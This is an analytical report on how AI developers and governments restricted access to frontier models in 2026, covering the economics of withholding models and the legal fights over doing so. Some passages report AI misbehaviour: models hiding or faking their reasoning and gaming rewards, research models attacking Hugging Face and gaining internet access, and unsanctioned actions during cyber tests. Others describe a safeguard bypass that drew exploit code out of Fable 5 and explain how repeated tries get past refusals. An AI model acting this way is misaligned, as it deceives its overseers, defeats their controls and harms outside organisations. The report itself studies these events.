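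By the rival test, there was then little reason to withhold exploit writing at Mythos Preview's level from qualified defenders. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. This is weak evidence that the model was safe, because little more than a month had passed and attackers rarely reveal which tools they use.

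Anthropic had announced its expansion plan before publishing these findings, so GLM-5.3 was probably not the only reason for it. The plan also followed the general aim of wider access that Anthropic had stated in April and June. But Anthropic had not committed to admitting more defenders when a particular rival caught up or a particular number of flaws had been fixed.

By October, Anthropic's restrictions depended less on which model a customer had. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of complete cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The company was now widening permission to use cyber abilities across several models.

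### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon

Two days before Astra's launch in September, OpenAI said that a small group responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government, would be the first to use Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI would admit more users through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", as Forlini reported. Calibration here means helping defenders while refusing attackers.

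OpenAI gave no pass mark for this test of safeguards. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and answered the other 8.5%, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance could be lower, because repeated attempts might alert OpenAI's monitoring. A useful pass mark would therefore cover persistent attackers and limit how often the model refuses legitimate defenders.

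In May OpenAI said it expected access to widen as identity checks, limits on approved uses and misuse monitoring improved. Those conditions are consistent with its September statement, but OpenAI did not tie wider access to a date, a number of repairs or a rival's release, so the company judges when the improvement is enough. GLM-5.3 weakened the case for withholding abilities it could already match, but it did not settle whether to restrict Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that had reached the company's "critical" level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight under the right conditions.

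The result of the rival test is clearer for some of Gemini 4 Carbon's abilities than for others. Google opened the model only to selected users in October. In Anthropic's November comparison, Carbon scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. On a software engineering test, Carbon scored 61.2% and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. Fable 5.2 was on general sale, so keeping Carbon from ordinary customers would do little to limit the spread of those abilities.

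The comparison includes no cyber score for Carbon, so it can't show whether rivals match it at writing exploits. It is also unclear whether Google set a condition or date for widening access. If Google restricted Carbon because it was concerned about cyberattacks, it could divide access as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. If the reason was a shortage of computers, customers couldn't work out from the safety tests how long they had to wait.

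## Keeping the strongest model for internal use

Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon all reached at least a few outside customers. A developer can also keep a model entirely for internal use. By late 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with all their strongest future models.

### The debate in November 2026

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told her that both companies had models far stronger than anything on sale, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

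When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it mainly feared what criminals would do with it. The employees also worried about what a model might do on its own. One reason for concern is reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error, using rewards. A capable model can learn to cheat for a higher score, including by getting round safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

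Some people want AI companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A company could still sell narrow products for business, science or mathematics that run on such a model, much as Claude Security runs on Mythos, without giving customers unrestricted use of the model itself. Others doubt that researchers will find a way to control stronger models and want companies to stop training them.

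An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In their answers, neither company committed to any of the options.

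Mills's sources show that the debate is real, but two dozen people are too few to establish how many employees hold each view. Some of the sources also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

A company may also keep a model internal for ordinary reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions it trains in normal research. Staff were nevertheless using it "heavily" for coding, long automated tasks and generating data.

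### How an unsold model can bring a return

A model that a company doesn't sell may still increase what it earns from its other models. The largest possible benefit is faster research. If staff use the model to design and run experiments, the company may have its next model ready to sell sooner.

The model can also write the company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of API error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so it probably would not have been done without Claude.

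A company can distill a strong model into cheaper ones by having it write examples for them to learn from or grade their answers. If better training data raised the company's gross profit on its existing products from $2 billion to $2.1 billion a month, the withheld model would be adding $100 million a month without being sold to customers. The cheaper models would need their own safety tests, because distillation can pass on dangerous skills.

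Scientific results are another possible return. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Such proofs are good publicity but earn little directly. The prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis is $1 million. A new drug could be worth far more, but clinical trials take years.

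Anthropic has told investors that AI-driven research is central to its future. From its prospectus, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as claiming that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their own successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The company therefore expects internal use of its models to help it compete, whether or not it also sells them.

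### Evidence that AI speeds up research

Anthropic has published several measurements of how much its models help its own staff.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code adopted per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Measures quantity, so it almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times the output with Mythos Preview as with no AI | Staff judged their own output |
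| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 52 times faster with Mythos Preview | People set the goal and the tests in advance |
| An open research problem in AI safety | AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap; two researchers recovered 23% | The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models |
| Choosing the next step at 129 points in real research sessions | Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time | Anthropic picked points where the researcher had gone off course |

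In the coding test, Opus 4 had achieved a threefold speedup a year earlier, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The safety problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The gap was the difference between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, while the two researchers worked for about a week. People still chose the problem and decided how to score it.

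These results are good evidence that AI speeds up well-defined parts of research, but they don't measure how much sooner a finished model goes on sale. Faster coding does not shorten a training run, and Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic also says progress could stall if models never acquire good research judgment or if chips and electricity run short, though it thinks this unlikely. Its broader warning that AI may soon improve itself did not convince critics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

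### How much sooner the next model must arrive

Permanently withholding the hypothetical model gives up $4 billion of gross profit. Suppose its successor will add $1 billion a month until a rival displaces it 20 months from now. If the successor launches in month 12, it makes $8 billion over eight months. If using the withheld model internally brings the launch forward to month eight, the successor has 12 months to earn and makes $12 billion. The extra $4 billion makes up for the profit lost by withholding the first model.

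The general rule is:

months needed = gross profit given up / successor's extra gross profit per month

Small changes in the assumptions leave much of the loss uncovered:

| What happens to the successor | Gain from the earlier launch | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Launches four months sooner; displacement date stays fixed | $4.0 billion | None |
| Launches two months sooner; displacement date stays fixed | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
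| Launches four months sooner but adds only $600 million a month | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Launches four months sooner, and the rival also arrives four months sooner | $0.4 billion | $3.6 billion |

In the last row, the company sells the successor for the same eight months as before. Its only gain is receiving $8 billion four months earlier, which is worth about $0.4 billion at a 15% yearly cost of capital. This case could easily occur if rivals also use internal models to speed up their research.

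Anthropic's figures might also make saving four months look easier than it is. The staff poll compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, but researchers who lose access to a new model still have the old one. If older models already triple their output and the withheld model quadruples it, the withheld model makes staff only a third faster than they are with the older models. If half the 12-month schedule is staff work and the other half is waiting for training runs, the staff work then takes four and a half months instead of six, which saves six weeks. To save four months, staff would have to work three times as fast as they do with the older models.

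A company can sell a model and also use it internally. If staff would have worked just as fast after a general release, their extra speed doesn't offset the cost of withholding the model. The only benefits that do are those that depend on keeping it private, such as having the use of computers that would otherwise have served customers, or an advantage over rivals who can't buy or copy the model.

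When a company decides whether to train a model it doesn't expect to sell, it can count all the time the model would save in developing its successor. The hypothetical model costs $3 billion to develop, and it would repay that by bringing the successor forward three months, even with no sales. But the company must be able to sell the successor. If it withholds the first model because nobody can control it, a stronger successor may have the same problem, and finishing it sooner would then earn nothing.

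### Who pays for the wait

The company has to pay for developing the successor and running the withheld model until the successor goes on sale. It can use profits from older models, cash investors have already supplied, or money raised through new shares and loans. For Anthropic, $4 billion is about 3% of the $131 billion it still has on hand. A developer that loses money on its existing products would have to ask investors for more, and they could not easily check its claims about how much the withheld model was helping.

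Waiting also becomes harder to fund over time. As rivals release better models, customers may leave the older products whose revenue funds the research. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have some legal room to accept such a loss, though stockholders would still bear most of the cost. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

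### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's experience shows that safety problems can interrupt internal use as well as sales. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had temporarily slowed down. It did so partly because models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face in July, and partly because Astra, then unreleased, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber ability.

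OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". A spokesperson told Forlini that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks". Astra came out on 3 September.

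A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI strengthened its defences during the pause and had teams of AI agents test them before training resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that OpenAI resumed internal use of its most advanced models, so staff had also been without them.

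The second pause lasted 11 days. In the invented example, delaying the successor's launch by 11 days would cost almost $0.4 billion if the rival's launch date did not change. The new requirements could affect release schedules for longer than the pause. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI now also reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

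Monitoring also makes internal use more expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion running a model would spend about another $200 million monitoring it.

### Harm before release

Internal use keeps a model away from criminals, and the developer can shut it down without cutting off any customers. It protects much less against misalignment, which can appear while a model is working for staff or being tested. Another unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

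Other developers have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists incidents that Anthropic and Meta reported from their internal testing. It also cites 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during cyber tests, most by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most profitable internal uses may also be the most dangerous. To speed up research, a model has to work on the company's own code, experiments and training data, which ordinary customers never touch. A hidden fault in the model could pass to its successor through the data it generates. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the model's access and checking its work, but both reduce the time the model saves.

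Rules that apply only at release would miss these dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes an exception for the most dangerous models, those that reach the Critical level, by requiring safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

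### What outsiders can examine

Outsiders who want to judge the safety of an internal model have to rely on the developer and whoever it invites in. Anthropic's own tests are becoming less informative. In its August risk report, the company had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

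Developers can let outsiders examine a model without selling it. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but BNN Bloomberg reported in October that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI controlled what the reviewers could see and whether they could return to check.

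### The gap between internal and public models

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, before any outside partner had it. When Anthropic announced the model in April, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for themselves. Public comparisons would then understate how far ahead the leading developers were. For example, AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months excludes models that AISI's testers have never seen.

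Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares how much computing people inside and outside the companies can use. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, worth roughly $1,250 at the highest current list prices. A subscriber paying $200 a month could use about 3 million tokens in the same time. Most businesses could afford $1,250 of tokens through an API, but they can't buy access to the unreleased model that Anthropic used.

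If internal models speed up research, the gap between them and public models could widen each year. Suppose a developer's internal model is six months ahead of the best public one. If it helps the developer make 18 months of progress in a year while everyone else makes 12, the lead grows to 12 months after one year and 18 months after two. Other leading developers with strong internal models might keep pace, so a few companies would share the advantage, but their customers, smaller competitors and most governments would fall further behind.

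In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that the two companies were deciding who could have the strongest security tools. Under an internal-only policy, only they would have those tools. A developer could share some of the benefits, such as repaired software or a new medicine, by selling narrow products, but it would still choose which problems the model worked on, and it could use the model to compete with its own customers. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI lets a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If only two or three companies had such models, only they would have that advantage, even if they had good reasons for not releasing the models.

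## When a government limits who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use some American models. It forced Anthropic to take two models offline and persuaded OpenAI to limit another to about 20 organisations.

### The events of June and July 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that told government agencies to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to the most capable models. The final order allowed 30 days for the government's review, down from 90 in an earlier version that Trump postponed signing in May, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

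Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received a letter from the Commerce Department, which enforces US export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so by midnight it had disabled the models for everyone. Quartz reported that the company had about 90 minutes' warning.

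The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

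Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, came to a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

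On 26 June OpenAI announced three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, and offered them only to the small approved group. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

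Anthropic added the classifier that blocked Amazon's method. It also promised to give officials more early access to its models, report serious bypasses to them and supply computing power for government tests. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What the law required and what was voluntary

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Could the developer refuse? |
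|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Early government access to new models | Executive order to federal agencies | Yes |
| 12 June | Ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence requirement under export control law | No, unless it won in court |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 for about 20 organisations | None; the government asked | Formally, yes |
| 30 June | End of the restrictions on Anthropic's models | Commerce's own decision | Does not apply |

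The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and the two can choose early users together.

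Under the order, these 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Press reports described the period as coming before public release. Only partners could use Mythos Preview for nine weeks. If Anthropic had gone through a full 30-day review before then, general release would have come about 13 weeks after the review began.

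The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. But it preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of them ten days later. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it sets up a substantial government system for reviewing models.

Commerce restricted Anthropic's models with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security, Commerce had regularly used these letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June letter as the first known use of export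 controls on a particular frontier model.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the letter was valid. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable does not fit this definition, because users see the model's answers but never its weights or code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can use the answers for distillation. But giving compiled software to a foreigner in the US does not count as an export under these rules, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the original code from it.

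The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover API access at all.

Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible. The model's weights are clearly technology, and some of its dangerous answers might count as information needed to develop controlled products, such as hacking tools. He was less sure that the law covered every use of the model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if existing law covered such access. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted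 it.

The government relied on a request to limit who could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told the government about its partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed official clearance, which in practice meant that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

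OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. But if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had received its order after refusing a request, so OpenAI had reason to expect similar treatment if it refused, and its compliance was only partly voluntary.

### How a government shutdown differs from a company's own delay

A government order can remove a model that customers have already built into their own software, whereas a company's delayed launch leaves them with the products they already use. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every system that might call Fable or Mythos, including tools that automatically adopt the newest model. Customers also had to check whether their contracts and data rules allowed another model before switching to it.

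Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. The same order would disrupt many more customers if it covered a model they had used for months. A company that restricts a model itself can still earn income from vetted customers, but an order like this would remove that income too. In June, even the approved users of Mythos 5 lost access.

Customers and investors also did not know when the models would return. Vercel, which resells access to models, told customers it did not know whether access would resume, according to Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

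FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives a wide range of possible dates for Fable's return. On 18 June the forecasting company's central estimate was 22 July, with about a 10% chance that the shutdown would last beyond January 2027. The next table applies these dates to the cost-of-delay calculation's invented model, which adds $500 million of gross profit a month for eight months.

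| Date of return | Days offline | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 (actual) | 19 | $0.3 billion |
| 22 July 2026 (central forecast) | 40 | $0.7 billion |
| 31 January 2027 (pessimistic forecast) | 233 | $3.8 billion |

In the pessimistic case, the developer would lose almost everything the model could earn before a rival displaced it. A company can plan its spending around a two-month delay it has chosen, but during a shutdown with no end date it has to keep enough cash for the worst case, even if the shutdown ends within weeks.

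The cost also depends on whether the government restricts rivals. A delay costs a developer far more when its rival still launches on schedule than when the rival's launch moves back by the same amount. An order against one company resembles the first case. A rule that delayed every leading developer equally would be closer to the second, although foreign developers outside the rule could still catch up.

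The government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. GPT-5.5 stayed on general sale throughout, and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but OpenAI could prepare for a staged launch and did not have to withdraw anything.

### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

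Anthropic has not published a figure for the sales it lost, but the earlier estimates for the Mythos Preview restriction allow a rough calculation. If Fable 5 would have raised revenue by 10%, its absence would have cost Anthropic about $46 million to $72 million of gross profit a week, or $125 million to $195 million over 19 days. The real loss was probably smaller, because customers take time to adopt a new model and many could use Opus instead.

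Almost all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, as Rijo reported. Anthropic could therefore absorb the loss, but the size of the loss is unknown because nobody knows what the company would have earned with Fable on sale.

Anthropic's prospectus focuses more on how such actions could harm the company later. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the company's warnings about two disputes with the government. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that those events might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions".

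The prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" from the June restrictions and says the government could take similar action again. Customers, partners, employees and investors might view the company less favourably, whatever the outcome of a dispute. A bank, for example, might choose a slightly weaker model that it expected to stay available.

FutureSearch expected little lasting effect on sales. It kept its central forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, because the order did not affect the Opus and Sonnet models behind Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing coding product. But it lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimate of the chance of a share offering by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%.

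After Commerce lifted the order, FutureSearch raised the pessimistic valuation to about $720 billion, recovering three quarters of the drop. According to its page, Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the June forecast, so the feared delay to the offering did not happen.

Traders also seem to have expected a short dispute. Oninvest reported that futures linked to Anthropic's value, traded on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, fell about 4% when the news broke, then rose above their earlier level within days. These futures let people bet on a private company's value, so their price is only a rough guide to what Anthropic's shareholders thought.

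### The case for official control

A government may know about threats that a developer cannot see. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with what it knows about foreign hackers, while a company mostly sees its own customers and test results. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the case for acting before every fact is clear. If officials believe that a bypass could give foreigners new cyber abilities, they can stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Stopping access first makes sense when the harm is irreversible, but the same reasoning could justify suspending almost any model unless officials also ask whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

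Under official control, a company also does not have the final say on whether its own product is safe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", as California Insider reported. Senator Bernie Sanders similarly objected that the June order did almost nothing to protect Americans because it was voluntary.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. While complying with the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government stop a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

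Regulating all frontier developers equally would make caution less expensive, because a developer that delayed a dangerous model would not lose customers to a rival that released one. Anthropic called for such regulation in June. The argument could be right even though the company has an obvious interest in it, having just lost access to its newest models while competitors kept selling theirs.

### The case against official control

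The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June order. The company had raised ethical and safety concerns about military use of AI and was challenging the Pentagon's risk label in court. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the restrictions as proof that he was right to exclude Anthropic.

His remarks do not prove that Commerce acted for political reasons. Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass, and the government soon restricted OpenAI as well. But Commerce had published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, so outsiders could not check whether it was treating Anthropic fairly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued that the country had an "informal" licensing system with no consistent rules, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. If officials refuse to clear a company under such a system, it has no criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to.

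Export controls may also work poorly for software. The R Street Institute argues that they depend on physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by serial number. An API does have a chokepoint, the developer's server, but the developer can enforce a nationality rule there only if it knows who its users are.

The ban affected defenders too. According to a letter reported by Gizmodo, American security professionals could no longer use the models to protect their systems. Rozenshtein warned that a ban covering the weights could exclude foreign researchers at Anthropic who were needed to fix the problem. Foreign allies had even less assurance of access, because Commerce restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first.

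Unpredictable rules could delay other launches. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the order might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. Foreign customers might also turn to suppliers in their own countries. Stamos thought the shutdown would help Chinese developers, whose models US officials cannot switch off.

OpenAI agreed to limit access to GPT-5.6 but objected to making such limits permanent. It wrote that government control of access should not become the "long-term default", because such control keeps the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. It described the limited preview as a short-term step towards a repeatable process and expected general release within weeks.

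The treatment of Terra supports OpenAI's objection. OpenAI said Terra was about as capable as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and cost half as much. Holding Terra back could therefore do little for security, but it kept customers paying the higher price. The case for limiting Sol was better, because it was OpenAI's strongest model for cybersecurity. But OpenAI's tests placed Sol below the company's Critical level. Sol found useful flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete exploit by itself.

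A published standard for bypasses would answer some of these complaints. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a bypass on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic helped write the standard and ran those tests, so a government laboratory should do the scoring. One candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

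### American and European rules in December 2026

Agencies had until 1 August to design the early-access scheme in Trump's June order. The order keeps the scheme voluntary and gives the agencies no new power to approve or block a release. But Commerce kept its export control powers when it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. An American developer can therefore decline an early review and still receive a compulsory order after launch, with little or no warning.

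California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. They do not need the state's permission to release the model.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also lets developers release models without a licence. It sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that they will. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

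These duties affect timing mainly because the developer has to do much of the work before launch. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, a developer normally gives the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the European market. An unfinished report could delay a launch, but the code does not let officials choose a model's first customers, whereas the US government chose them for GPT-5.6.

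The EU's rules cover models supplied commercially in Europe, even if they are free or offered only to vetted customers. A developer can postpone the duties that come with a European launch by releasing the model elsewhere first, but it loses European sales in the meantime.

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act as adopted, this power began on 2 August 2026, as did the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European customers could therefore lose a model after launch too. But the Act sets out the provider's duties in advance, and the provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

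## Holding back while rivals release and investors wait

If only one company restricts its model, it may lose customers without making anyone much safer, because a rival can sell those customers something similar. Two companies may therefore both release models that each would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same.

### Why two cautious companies might both release

Suppose companies A and B finish similar models on the same day, and both need two more months to prepare safeguards. The figures here are invented:

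- Each company makes $4 billion in gross profit if both launch at once, or $3.9 billion in today's money if both wait.
- A company that launches alone takes $1 billion of that profit from the other.
- Each early launch costs both companies $0.5 billion on average, because a serious attack would bring new restrictions on the whole industry.

| | B holds back | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A $3.9 billion, B $3.9 billion | A $2.5 billion, B $4.5 billion |
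| **A releases at once** | A $4.5 billion, B $2.5 billion | A $3.0 billion, B $3.0 billion |

A makes $0.6 billion more by releasing than by holding back if B holds back, and $0.5 billion more if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and make $3 billion each, although each would have made $3.9 billion if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if an early launch is costly enough to the company that makes it. If each early launch cost both companies $1.2 billion, each would do better to wait, whatever the other did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so even a self-interested developer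 may do better not to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which developers race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen in the example if one early launch causes all the damage and a second adds none. If A expects B to launch, A will suffer the damage either way, so it might as well launch and keep its customers. But if A expects B to wait, A's own launch would cause the damage, and a large enough loss would deter it. Each company's decision can therefore depend more on what it expects the other to do than on the size of the danger.

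### What would make restraint pay

A company with a large lead can hold back a model more easily, though it still loses something by waiting. If it is eight months ahead, it can wait two months and still launch first, but if it is only one month ahead, the same delay would mean launching after its rival.

Companies can also agree to hold back on condition that others do, but only if they can check that the others are complying. In the example, A gains $0.6 billion by breaking an agreement to wait. If B responds by releasing its next model early, A then loses $0.9 billion, so cheating doesn't pay. If B had only a 50% chance of noticing, A's expected loss would fall to $0.45 billion, and cheating would pay. B's threat to release early also fails to deter A if A thinks its current model will win the race permanently, because A then expects no later round in which B could retaliate.

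A shared rule that fined companies more than $0.6 billion for an early launch would make waiting the better choice for both. Liability for harm would have a similar effect. If each early launch did an average of $2 billion of damage to outsiders, and the company responsible had to pay for it, launching alone would earn $2.5 billion instead of $4.5 billion.

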